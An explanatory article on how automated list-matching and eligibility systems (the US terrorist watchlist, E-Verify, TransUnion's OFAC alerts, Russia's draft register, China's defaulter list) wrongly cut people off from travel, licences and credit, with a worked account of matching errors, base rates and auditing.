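# How automated systems cut people off from travel, licences and credit, and how the losses compound

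## What an automated cut-off is

An automated cut-off is a decision to refuse someone a service or withdraw it, made by a computer system alone or by an employee acting on a flag the system raised. The service may be a flight, a passport, a driving licence, a bank account or a loan, and the system may be run by a public agency or a company.

Most cut-offs begin with a list, meaning any register, watchlist, blacklist or database whose entries lead organisations to refuse or restrict people. An entry is one person's record on a list. The US No Fly List keeps people off aircraft, while China's defaulter list and a draft Russian register attach several restrictions to one entry. A cut-off can also come from a score that software calculates on the spot, as when a lender's system rejects a loan application.

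### One case from start to finish

In this invented example, Anna Berg is a courier who drives a van. Another Anna Berg, born in the same year, lives across the city and has not paid a $400 court fine.

A court clerk types the debt into a state register of unpaid fines, creating an accurate entry. Overnight, the licensing agency's computer compares the register with its file of drivers, using only names and years of birth. It records a match for the courier, which is a finding that she is the person in the entry. The program then suspends her licence. Nobody at the agency does a prior review, which is a human check made before a cut-off takes effect.

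The agency sends the suspension to the courier's insurer, which cancels her cover. The state reports the debt, now attached to the courier's details, to a credit bureau, which collects records of people's debts and supplies them to lenders. The insurer and the bureau are downstream users, organisations that act on an entry they did not create. A letter about the suspension goes to the debtor's address, so the courier learns of the suspension three weeks later, when a police officer stops her van. Her employer stops giving her shifts. She misses a loan payment, and the bureau adds that to her file. Losses are compounding when one cut-off makes another more likely or makes the first harder to reverse.

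The courier files an appeal, which here means any challenge made after the cut-off, from a complaint to a lawsuit. A clerk compares the full dates of birth, sees the mistake and lifts the suspension. She can drive again, but the bureau still shows a $400 debt that was never hers, so she is not fully reinstated. Reinstatement means restoring the service and correcting the records that caused its loss.

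There have been similar real cases. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes the Federal Parent Locator Service, a US program that compares child-support orders with a national database of new employees and alerts state agencies when it finds a match. The program has flagged people who only shared a name with a parent who owed child support. Some of them received no notice, so the state won its case by default and could then take part of their wages, revoke their driving and professional licences, and report the debt to credit agencies. One man wrongly linked to a $206,000 debt needed a lawyer and more than two months to convince a California prosecutor's office of the mistake. Citron drew these accounts largely from press reports and a legislative briefing, which show that this sequence happens but not how often.

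### Eligibility and enforcement

An eligibility system is used to decide, on request, whether a person may have a loan, a passport or a job. An enforcement system withdraws a service because of something that happened elsewhere. The courier's licensing agency, for example, stopped her licence to force payment of a fine, although it had no complaint about her driving.

E-Verify, an online service that US employers use to check a new worker's right to work, belongs to the eligibility group. *Big Data Blacklisting* (Hu, 2016) describes the process. The employer enters the worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the service compares them with Social Security and immigration records, usually within seconds. If they do not match, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation" and the worker has eight federal working days to contact the government. If the worker does not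 resolve the problem, the employer receives a final nonconfirmation and may dismiss them. When Hu wrote, workers had no formal way to appeal that final result.

The distinction affects what a person can do about a refusal. An applicant for a loan generally knows that a decision is coming and can bring documents, whereas enforcement can affect someone who has applied for nothing, based on facts held by a different organisation. The clerk at the licensing agency could undo the agency's own match, but if the court had recorded the fine wrongly, only the court could have corrected it. A fine that stops a licence in spring may also count against a loan application in autumn.

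### Fixed rules and learned models

Most systems that cut people off apply rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if a fine is 90 days overdue, suspend the licence". In the government systems that Citron examined, "decision tables" hold the conditions, and a separate program, the "rules engine", applies them to each case. Data-matching programs compare two or more databases and estimate how likely two records are to describe the same person. Citron's remaining category is data mining, which searches large databases for patterns and correlations.

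A learned model's rule comes from past cases instead of from a programmer. A lender might train a model on 100,000 old loans, use it to estimate each new applicant's chance of default, and refuse everyone above 10 per cent. People choose the training data and the threshold, but nobody writes down why one applicant comes out at 9 per cent and another at 11. Someone challenging a fixed rule can ask which condition applied and which fact satisfied it. That question may have no short answer for a learned model, because many facts each change the score a little. Correcting one of them may therefore not change the outcome.

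The field's terms can blur this line. Like a 2014 White House report, Hu treats E-Verify as a "big data" program, although its central step is comparing a worker's details with existing records. The line may also shift, since Statewatch, a group that monitors state surveillance and is sharply critical of watchlists, reports continuing efforts to add machine learning to the information systems behind them.

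Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but they can be wrong on a large scale. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, according to Citron. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Programmers are often tempted to simplify the law when they code it. Federal law, for example, limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, subject to six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, and the three-month limit is far easier to code than the exceptions. A patient denied Medicaid under the Colorado rule could prove her identity and every fact in her file and still be refused. She needed the code corrected, which would also help everyone else the rule had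 wrongly excluded.

### False matches and wrong entries

Even when the rule is sound, a list can wrongly cut someone off in two ways. In a false match, the system links someone to another person's entry, as happened to the courier. A wrong entry concerns the right person but is untrue, out of date or outside the list's own criteria. If the fine had been the courier's own, and she had paid it in March without the court recording the payment, hers would have been a wrong entry.

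*Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew the same distinction for the US terrorist watchlist. It separated people whose names only resemble a listed name from people whose names are on the list by mistake. The second group included people who no longer belonged on the list because of later events, the Sun Journal, a US newspaper, reported at the time. About half of the tens of thousands of names that raised questions between December 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. That share covers only the doubtful cases that screeners referred for checking, so it is not an error rate for travellers in general.

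A false match calls for more information about the person. *Correcting False Positives*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, gives the example of an airline passenger whom a watchlist program flags because it treats "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" as one name and has nothing else to compare. A birth date or an identity number could tell the two men apart. The watchlist entry should stay unchanged, since it correctly describes someone else. But the system needs a lasting note that this passenger is a different man, or it will flag him again on his next trip. Hu describes a case in Muscogee County, Georgia, where officials sent letters to 700 voters after a program matched them to convicted felons by name alone. More than a third called to say the letter was a mistake.

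Extra identification does not help when an entry is wrong, because it only confirms that the system has found the right person. The body that made the entry has to correct or delete it, and so does every organisation with a copy. Juan Carlos Ochoa, a car dealership employee in Arizona, had been a US citizen since 2000, but E-Verify could not confirm his citizenship, apparently because the State Department had never told the Social Security Administration. According to Hu, his employer dismissed him, the power company cut off his electricity, and he paid more than $400 for a new naturalisation certificate. Other entries are harder to prove wrong. Statewatch describes the case of Aswad Khan, who refused to become an FBI informant. He and his lawyers believe that the FBI then put him on a watchlist. If they are right, the entry identifies the right man but was made for a reason the list's rules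 do not allow.

Eligibility systems that look people up in a database can also fail by missing the right record. Jessica St. Pierre, a US citizen in Florida, lost her job after an E-Verify error and spent three months out of work. Her government record needed no correction. She later learned, with help from a legal centre, that the error allegedly occurred because her employer had typed two spaces after her surname in the query.

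The people affected often cannot tell which fault they face, or whether there is one. GAO found that US citizens and residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to the government's travel redress office between December 2021 and September 2023, and that the vast majority had nothing to do with the terrorist watchlist. Some of the travellers had been randomly selected for screening. A complaints process therefore has to find out what happened before it can fix anything. If it can only delete people from the list, it cannot help someone with a false match, because that person was never on it.

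### Why organisations automate

The most obvious reason to automate these decisions is volume. Citron mentions a US border program that gave risk scores to 400 million international passengers a year, far more than any staff could look up by hand. Speed also matters, because an airline or an employer wants an answer while the person is waiting.

Automation also saves money. Florida cut its social services department's staff by 43 per cent after automating its benefits programme, and Texas expected to shed 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. Hu points out that when checking and restricting people costs almost nothing, expense no longer limits how many people an agency restricts.

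Software treats like cases alike, as supporters also point out, but this means it can repeat the same error in every similar case, so consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate. Colorado's error rate on food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before its new system went live to 7.4 per cent in the following year, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent.

Sometimes the law requires an organisation to screen people. Arizona requires every employer to check new workers through E-Verify, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law. Federal law requires state agencies to act quickly on child-support matches. In 2017 the United Nations Security Council required member states to develop watchlists or databases of known and suspected terrorists for screening travellers. Statewatch regards this duty as a licence for repression. An employer or agency under such a duty can improve its checks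 and its letters, but it cannot decide to stop screening.

### Citron's and Hu's arguments

Citron's article concerns due process, the US constitutional guarantee that government will act fairly before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Under twentieth-century law, an agency deciding about one person owed that person notice and a hearing, and an agency making a rule for everyone generally had to publish a draft and invite comments. Citron argues that automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, without the protections required for either. The Colorado software decided individual claims, and wherever its code departed from the statute, it also made a new rule that nobody had debated.

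Hearings do not easily repair this. Officials tend to trust a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit. An expert examination of the software looks far too expensive for one claimant, even if it would correct thousands of later decisions, so Citron wants courts to count the benefit to those later decisions too.

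The other remedies are practical. Systems should keep audit trails that record the facts and the rule behind each step of a decision. Hearing officers should receive training about automation bias and explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. Vendors should release their systems' source code to the public. Agencies should test the software before launch and after every policy change, using scenarios devised by independent experts. They should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as those where a statute provides that an official "may" act. Citron allows exceptions to the advance notice and open code requirements for security lists.

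These measures suit some faults better than others. An audit trail would have shown the courier's clerk at once that the program had compared only a name and a birth year, and good test cases should have exposed the fault in Colorado's cancer rule. Neither would reveal that a court had failed to record a payment, because software that applies a correct rule to a false fact passes its tests.

Hu asks whether the screening should take place at all. Hu defines "big data blacklisting" as the process by which database results make a person administratively "guilty until proven innocent", and applies the term to programs that control work, voting, immigration status and flying. Hu argues that fair procedure is not enough, because improving the hearing still assumes that the government may make people's rights depend on a database. Hu relies instead on substantive due process, the doctrine under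 which courts ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict a liberty. If courts recognised freedom from such blacklisting as a fundamental liberty, the government would have to show that a program was necessary, narrowly tailored and in the service of a compelling interest. If they do not, Hu suggests a process for the No Fly List in which people can question witnesses and challenge the evidence directly.

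Hu's test could narrow or end a list even if every entry on it was accurate, which Citron's audit trails and test cases could not do. However, Hu was proposing new law, and acknowledged that existing case law did not appear to recognise the claim. The supporting cases, including Ochoa's and St. Pierre's, are individual allegations gathered largely from advocacy groups and the press, so they illustrate the harm but do not measure it. Hu also leaves private blacklisting aside, because the argument rests on constitutional limits on government. The courier could use it against the state that suspended her licence, but not against the insurer that cancelled her cover.

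## Matching a person to a list

The courier in the invented example lost her licence because a program compared two databases using only name and year of birth. Every cut-off that starts from a list depends on a similar comparison between the details an organisation holds about someone and those in a list entry. Its accuracy depends on which details are compared and how much they can differ and still count as a match. It also depends on how rare listed people are among those screened, which designers often overlook.

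### Comparing two records

The simplest method compares an identifier that an authority has issued to only one person, such as a passport number. If both records contain the same number, the program reports a match. This works well unless someone has mistyped a digit. Such an error can hide a true match or produce a false match with a stranger, and it is one way that living people end up in the US government's file of deaths. Many sources have no such number, and some contain only names.

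Without a number, the program has to rely on names and birth dates. The 2010 US census counted more than 2.4 million people with the surname Smith and more than a million with the surname Garcia, according to *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises US credit reporting. The opinion also cites an estimate of more than 30,000 people called James Smith. A birth date narrows the match a great deal, but people between 20 and 80 have only about 21,900 possible birth dates. If most of the James Smiths are in that age range, each of them shares a name and full birth date with about one other on average.

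Programs usually convert names to capitals and remove accents, hyphens and stray spaces before comparing them. This step should remove differences like the two extra spaces that allegedly led to Jessica St. Pierre losing her job. It does not solve transliteration, which means rewriting a name from one script in another. One Arabic name can become Mohamed, Mohammed or Muhammad in Latin letters, and one Chinese surname can become Chen or Chan, depending on whether the writer follows Mandarin or Cantonese. A man may therefore have one spelling on his passport and another on his bank account, and an exact comparison would treat him as two people.

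Approximate matching allows for such differences. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" differ by one letter out of eight, so they score 0.88. "Mohamed" and "Muhammad" are also the same name, but they need three edits and score 0.63, while the different names "Martin" and "Marvin" score 0.83. Any threshold low enough to match "Mohamed" with "Muhammad" therefore also matches "Martin" with "Marvin".

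Other programs compare sounds. Soundex, an old coding system designed for English pronunciation, usefully gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code, but it does the same for "Robert" and "Rupert". Some systems use tables of known variants, which handle transliteration better, but only for the names the tables include.

The program then has to combine the fields into one score. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a standard method in 1969. For each field, the designer estimates two probabilities:

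- *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person
- *u*, the chance that it agrees when they describe different people

Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) points to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. If the fields are independent, each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

About 0.8 per cent of Americans are called Smith. If *m* is 0.95, two records that share that surname gain about 7 points. A surname that only 3,000 Americans have would add about 17. A system that gives every surname the same number of points gives too many to a shared "Smith" or "Garcia", and so produces more false matches for people with common names. Designers can estimate *m* and *u* from past data, so the scoring is partly learned, but people still choose the fields.

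They also choose the threshold, the score above which the system counts two records as a match. Some systems have two thresholds and send any pair that scores between them to an employee. Simpler systems replace the score with a fixed rule. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the tenant-screening company RealPage required an exact match only on the surname and accepted an inexact match on first name, middle name and birth date. According to the complaint, landlords therefore received reports on applicants that contained other people's criminal records.

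### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose a bank screens one million customers against a list, and 20 of them are on it. The system finds 95 per cent of listed people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It produces 19 true matches and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 per cent of 999,980), so only about 2 per cent of its matches are right.

Both error rates look low, but the result is poor because so few of the people screened are on the list. Their share, called the base rate, is 20 in a million here. With 50,000 unlisted customers for every listed one, even a small error rate among the unlisted produces far more false matches than true ones.

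Now suppose the bank also compares birth dates, and that this removes 99 per cent of the false matches and none of the true ones. About 10 false matches remain beside the 19 true ones, so about 66 per cent of the matches are correct. The improvement depends on the birth dates on the list being correct. If two of the 19 entries had the wrong birth date, the check would discard those true matches, and the bank would miss three listed customers instead of one.

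Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table uses invented rates for the same million customers, without the birth-date check, and assumes an employee needs ten minutes to examine each match.

| Threshold | Listed people found, out of 20 | False matches | Share of matches that are right | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,670 hours |
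| Middle | 19 | 1,000 | 2% | 170 hours |
| High | 14 | 100 | 12% | 19 hours |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds one more listed person but wrongly matches 9,000 more customers. Raising it from middle to high wrongly matches 900 fewer customers but misses six listed people instead of one. Checking an extra field, such as birth date, can do better than any of these thresholds because it adds evidence.

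A bank may be fined if it misses a listed customer, but a false match harms the customer, who may lose an account. If the bank refuses everyone flagged without examining the matches, it also saves staff time, so it has little reason of its own to raise the threshold for a match.

Unless the bank keeps a lasting note of each false match, next month's screening will flag the same thousand customers again.

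### The US terrorist watchlist and air passengers

The US government's terrorist watchlist holds names, birth dates and biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, manages the list. A 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put the list's size at about 1.1 million people. A 2023 staff report for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee put it at about 1.8 million records in November 2022, but one person may have several records. The list had 150,000 records in 2004. US citizens and permanent residents made up less than 0.5 per cent of the list in 2019. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the oversight board has since shrunk to one member.

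A longer list produces more false matches, because the program compares each traveller with more entries. If a rule made a false match once in ten million comparisons, about 0.1 per cent of travellers would get a false match against a list of 10,000 entries, as in the bank example. Against 1.1 million entries, about 10 per cent would. A rule that works on a short list can therefore fail on a long one, though these figures are not an estimate for the watchlist, because real errors cluster on people with common names.

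GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) gives the current official standard for the US terrorist watchlist. An agency that nominates someone must generally have specific information that, taken as a whole, creates a "reasonable suspicion" that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been or intends to be, which includes preparing for terrorism or helping it. A criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence. The nominating agency reviews the case, then the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center does, and the Threat Screening Center makes the final decision. The nomination must also include enough identifying information for analysts to tell whether someone matches the entry.

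The No Fly List is a subset of the watchlist with stricter criteria, which GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) sets out. Besides meeting the reasonable suspicion standard, the person must pose one of two threats:

- committing an act of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland, or a US government facility abroad and its staff
- engaging in a violent act of terrorism anywhere, with the capability to carry it out

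People on this list may not board a flight to, from or over the United States. People on two other subsets, the Selectee List and the Expanded Selectee List, can usually fly after extra screening. The Expanded Selectee List requires only reasonable suspicion, while the Selectee List has further criteria that the government keeps secret. A separate category covers people who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard themselves but are associates of suspected terrorists.

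Airlines send each passenger's full name, birth date and gender to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which compares them with the lists. This database matching does not require predicting what the passenger will do. The government does not disclose which identifying details an entry in each subset must contain, so outsiders cannot calculate how likely a false match is.

In some settings, a first match is provisional. When a police officer's database search during a traffic stop shows a possible watchlist match, the officer is instructed to contact the Threat Screening Center, which confirms or rejects it. However, at 12 of the 26 law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed in four states, officers did not consistently report these encounters when they should have. The interviews do not represent the whole country, but when officers do not contact the center, the doubt about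 the driver's identity remains unresolved.

Besides false matches between people with similar details, GAO describes errors in the list itself. Information against someone may turn out to be false, or a person may remain on the list after cutting ties with a suspect. An innocent traveller's details can also get into a suspect's record. This last error is especially hard to detect by matching, because the traveller's own passport number or birth date would confirm the match until someone removed those details from the record.

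To stop an ordinary false match from recurring at the airport, travellers can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If it finds that TSA has mistaken someone for a listed person, TSA adds that traveller to its Cleared List, a register of people whom its screening has wrongly matched before. The traveller may also receive a seven-digit redress number to enter when buying a ticket. The number is unique to the traveller, so screening no longer has to rely on a name and birth date that the listed person may share.

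At the border, Customs and Border Protection keeps a separate record. When the Threat Screening Center tells the agency that a traveller was misidentified, the agency creates an override, an instruction not to send that person for further inspection over the same match. None of these measures prevents the first mistake or extra screening that has another cause. The Senate committee's staff counted at least 22 possible reasons for extra screening.

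The redress figures do not provide an error rate either. Only 289 of the roughly 20,000 inquiries that GAO examined concerned people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. In 21 of those cases (about 7 per cent), the person had been misidentified. The figures omit anyone who missed one flight and never complained, as well as the number of travellers screened.

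### TransUnion's terrorist-name alert

TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, sold a product that matched people much more crudely. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people with whom US businesses may not deal, including terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2002 TransUnion began offering lenders an alert when a customer's name appeared on the list, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split*, an article from the law firm Wiley. Lenders had a reason to buy the alert because businesses that deal with a listed person can face harsh fines. The software used a fixed rule that compared only first and last names, although TransUnion could have run more accurate searches, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020).

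In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. They had chosen one and agreed a price when the dealership ran a credit check. The salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". According to the lower court's account, which TransUnion (2020) filed with its petition to the Supreme Court, the credit report flagged his name as matching one in the OFAC database and gave the names and birth dates of the two listed men he had supposedly matched. One was Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951. The report therefore contained the information needed for a better comparison, but the program had not used it.

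TransUnion had already lost a case about this practice. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), another federal appeals court held that comparing names alone did not meet the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirement that credit bureaus follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". TransUnion's files had shown that the alert on Cortez's report was about somebody else.

Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people to whom TransUnion had sent letters about possible OFAC matches. A jury awarded the group $60 million, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding that TransUnion had broken the law. It also held that the violation was wilful, because the *Cortez* ruling should have made the company's duty clear.

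In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether every member of the group had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, which requires a concrete harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), TransUnion had sent possible lenders reports containing the alert for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The Court held that those people had suffered a concrete harm, similar to damage to their reputation, but that the other 6,332 had not, because nobody outside the company had seen the inaccurate alerts in their files.

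SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* records a five-to-four vote. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that violating a right created by law should be enough to let someone sue. He also noted that people without standing in federal court might still be able to sue in state courts. The parties settled, and the trial court gave final approval in December 2022.

In practice, the ruling affected when a person can claim damages in federal court. It did not approve name-only matching. If a bureau holds a false alert but has not sent it out, the person may have to wait to sue until a lender sees it, and by then the loan may be lost. An auditor can look for such alerts earlier, because an auditor does not need to show that anyone has been harmed.

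Other companies used similar methods. In 2014 a background-screening company settled a federal complaint that it had relied on names alone when telling employers that job applicants might be registered sex offenders. In July 2017, under a settlement with state attorneys general, the three nationwide credit bureaus began requiring each public record to include a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a birth date. They removed records that lacked these details and, from April 2018, stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens altogether. This prevented false matches to those records, but lenders also lost the accurate matches.

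The CFPB said in its 2021 opinion that any credit bureau or background-screening company that matches by name alone violates the accuracy requirement. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB did not dispute their content in the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and the law and the *Cortez* ruling remain in place.

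### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first check the match fields, which are the details the program compares, and how often each one is empty. A system that compares birth dates "where available" relies on the name alone for every entry without a birth date. The organisation should also be able to produce a written rule for handling missing fields. The auditor can then pick some recent matches and check whether the organisation already held a detail that would have ruled them out, as TransUnion did for Cortez.

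The organisation should be able to state its threshold, who chose it, and how the numbers of true and false matches would change if the threshold were higher or lower. If a vendor supplied the software, the organisation may have kept the default threshold without anyone considering how it would affect the organisation's own customers.

A false-match rate should state what it is a percentage of. In the bank example, the system wrongly matched 0.1 per cent of unlisted customers, and 98 per cent of its matches were wrong. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the lower one. An auditor needs both, based on a sample of the system's matches that someone has checked against identity documents. Missed matches require a separate test, because a bank with 20 listed customers in a million has too few to show how often the system misses one. The auditor can enter a few hundred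 altered versions of listed names and count how many the system finds.

Finally, the auditor should ask for error rates by name origin. Census research cited by the CFPB found that 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic people in the United States, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white people. Surnames are also more concentrated among Asian and Black Americans than among white Americans. The same matching threshold can therefore produce more false matches for some groups, although these figures indicate a risk and don't measure any system's errors. Names transliterated from other scripts add to the problem because their spelling varies.

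To measure the difference, the auditor can run invented customers through the system, giving them realistic birth dates and names from each group that are not on the list. The samples have to be large. With 1,000 customers in each group, false-match rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent produce about one and three false matches, a difference that could easily be chance. With 20,000 in each group, the expected numbers are 20 and 60. If a gap of that size appears, the organisation can require a full birth date before it accepts a match, or give common surnames fewer points, and then repeat the test.

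## Attaching several penalties to one entry

The false match directly caused the courier to lose only her driving licence. Her other losses followed because an insurer, a credit bureau and an employer each reacted to the suspension or the debt. Some laws remove those intermediate steps through bundled penalties, which attach several restrictions to a single entry. Russia applies them to men who ignore a military summons, China to people who disobey a court judgment, and the United States to parents who fall behind on child support. All three systems use fixed rules and database lookups, not a learned model, to determine who loses what.

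Attaching several penalties to one entry multiplies the effect of any error in the list. If 2 per cent of 100,000 entries are wrong, a law with one penalty imposes 2,000 unjustified restrictions, while a law with seven imposes 14,000 on the same 2,000 people.

### Russia's draft register

Russia expects most men aged 18 to 30 to perform compulsory military service. In *Russia's New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer*, the political analyst Stanovaya (2023) writes that the draft was relatively easy to dodge when officials served papers in person. In April 2023 parliament approved a national electronic register that collects data from medical, court, tax and other records. Draft offices can now send a summons through Gosuslugi, the state website where Russians also pay fines and apply for passports. The penalties apply even to men without an account there.

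The rules are in the federal law on military duty, *О воинской обязанности и военной службе* (1998), and later amendments have changed some of the dates. Suppose a draft office posts a summons on 1 April, telling a man to report on 28 April. He may not leave the country from 1 April. The summons counts as delivered on 8 April, seven days after posting, and within a day the register sends him a warning about further penalties. If he has no valid excuse and still has not reported 20 calendar days after the appointment, on 18 May, six more restrictions follow:

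- He cannot register as a sole trader.
- He cannot register as a self-employed taxpayer.
- The property registry suspends any registration of real estate in his name.
- He may not drive.
- He cannot register a vehicle.
- Lenders must refuse him new loans.

The register generates both decisions automatically, and the military commissar, who heads the draft office, signs them electronically. The law does not require the commissar to examine the case first. The decision then goes to the agencies that enforce it. The interior ministry's order on driving restrictions, *Об утверждении Порядка ограничения права на управление транспортными средствами* (МВД России, 2023), requires the restriction to reach the traffic police database within a day, either through an official or by automatic transfer. Regional governments may also withhold regional payments and benefits.

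A man can avoid the later penalties if he documents a valid reason for his absence. The law accepts an illness or injury that left him unfit for work, the grave illness or funeral of a close relative, and events outside his control. A draft board or court can accept other reasons. Once he reports or proves his excuse, the register has a day to issue a decision lifting all the restrictions. He can also appeal, but Stanovaya points out that the restrictions will probably take effect before a draft board or court considers his case.

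### When the exit ban starts

Published accounts differ on when the exit ban begins. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Conscripted Men With Expanded FSB Powers* puts it seven days after posting, when the summons counts as delivered. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts it on the day of posting.

An amendment probably explains the difference. The April 2023 wording tied the ban to delivery of the summons, but that August, according to TASS's *Draftees to no longer be able to leave country after receiving summons*, President Putin signed a law that starts the ban on the day the office issues the summons or posts it in the register. Someone relying on the older rule might book a flight for the third day after posting and be unable to board.

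The law imposes the later penalties only for ignoring a delivered summons, but their 20-day deadline runs from the appointment. Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* gives a 27-day deadline, apparently by adding the seven days to the 20. That matches the law only if the appointment falls on the day of delivery.

The appointment date also affects how soon a man can end the ban by reporting. Before November 2025, an office could keep someone in the country for months by choosing a distant date. Offices now cannot set a date more than 30 days after posting, as Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) explains.

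### How far Russia applies the law

The authorities began using the exit ban before the other penalties, but unevenly. In September 2025 a 28-year-old man reported that border guards at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport had stopped him from going on holiday, days after he received a summons for an appointment 44 days away. iStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) called this the first known case, but reported a suspicion that the case was fake, because the notice he photographed did not name a draft office.

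In October 2025 the lawyer Artem Klyga told the EUAA that the restrictions on driving, loans, property and business registration were not yet in use. Another EUAA source described travellers who were able to leave Russia because border control did not detect their summonses. In late December Klyga said in a radio interview that most people with a summons could still leave, and he told Meduza that nobody had set out how the other bans should take effect. One Meduza reader received a notice in November that restrictions applied to him but was still able to borrow money.

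In March 2026 Kohanets, relaying The Moscow Times and a group of conscientious objectors, described the first known case of penalties beyond the exit ban. A conscript in Kaliningrad had ignored a summons to update his personal details in November 2025. About 20 days after the appointment, the register generated a decision with five restrictions, on both kinds of business registration, real estate, driving and vehicle registration.

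That decision did not include loans, perhaps partly because the law does not mention banks among the agencies that receive the register's decision. The Kaliningrad case is good evidence that the register had started to issue the later penalties, but weaker evidence that every agency enforced them, because the reader who kept borrowing had also received a notice.

By late summer there were many more reports from the border. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted the rights project Idite Lesom, and nearly a third of them (23) had failed. Men who have trouble at the border are more likely to contact a rights group, so the share among all conscripts who tried to leave could be much lower. 24 Канал's *Запрет на выезд из России для призывников* (2026) describes a man who checked the register before a flight to Yerevan and found no ban. Border guards turned him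 away, and the register changed to "prohibited" a few minutes later. In Novosibirsk, a draft office cancelled a man's summons after border guards had turned him away, but guards turned him away again two days later.

The ban has also affected a service outside the law's list of six. A 25-year-old named Konstantin applied for a foreign-travel passport and was refused two weeks later because his draft office had restricted him from leaving the country, according to The Moscow Times' *Россиянам начали отказывать в выдаче загранпаспортов из-за ограничений военкоматов* (2026). His losses compound in a small way, since he will still need a passport after the office lifts the ban.

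Pressorg24's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026), which relays The Moscow Times and Idite Lesom, describes the clearest case of a wrong entry. A 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region tried to fly abroad from Krasnodar in September 2026. In November 2025 he had answered a summons to check his military records, and staff had pasted a mobilisation order into his papers. The register nevertheless recorded that he had not appeared, so his draft office restricted his travel. He had seen no notice of a ban in the register before his trip.

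His recorded status was false, even though the office had evidence that he had attended. The exit ban also should not have applied to him, because the 2023 wording limits it to men liable for conscription, and he had finished his service in 2024 and moved to the reserve. The six later penalties, however, cover anyone on the military register. A program that checked each man's category before issuing an exit ban would have stopped this one despite the wrong status.

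Some men may escape the register altogether. Meduza cites an iStories investigation, based on a cyberattack on the system's developer, that found functions for quietly deleting people's records and cancelling their summonses. It is not known whom the military meant to protect.

Russia has since extended the approach to other conduct. In October 2026 the justice ministry opened a register of people abroad with unpaid fines, and the penalties for those listed include frozen bank accounts, a blocked Gosuslugi account and a ban on property deals, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минюст России запустил реестр лиц под «временными ограничениями»* (2026).

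### China's list of judgment defaulters

An entry on China's best-known blacklist starts with a lawsuit. Suppose a shop owner loses a case and must pay a supplier 80,000 yuan. If he does not pay, the supplier can ask the court to enforce the judgment, and the court sends the shop owner a notice warning him about the list. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2013 and revised in 2017, the court can list him only if he has also done something such as refusing to pay despite being able to, hiding assets, filing a false statement of property or obstructing officers. The president of the court signs the decision to list him.

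The rules exempt children, as well as debtors who have offered enough security or whose seized assets cover the debt. Guidance from 2019 lets judges grant a grace period of one to three months before the entry takes effect.

Everyone on the list receives a separate order restricting their spending. It bars them from flights, high-speed trains with a G number, soft sleeper berths, and expensive hotels and holidays. It also bars them from buying property or sending their children to expensive private schools. Agreements between the court and dozens of government bodies add limits on loans, public-sector jobs and senior company posts.

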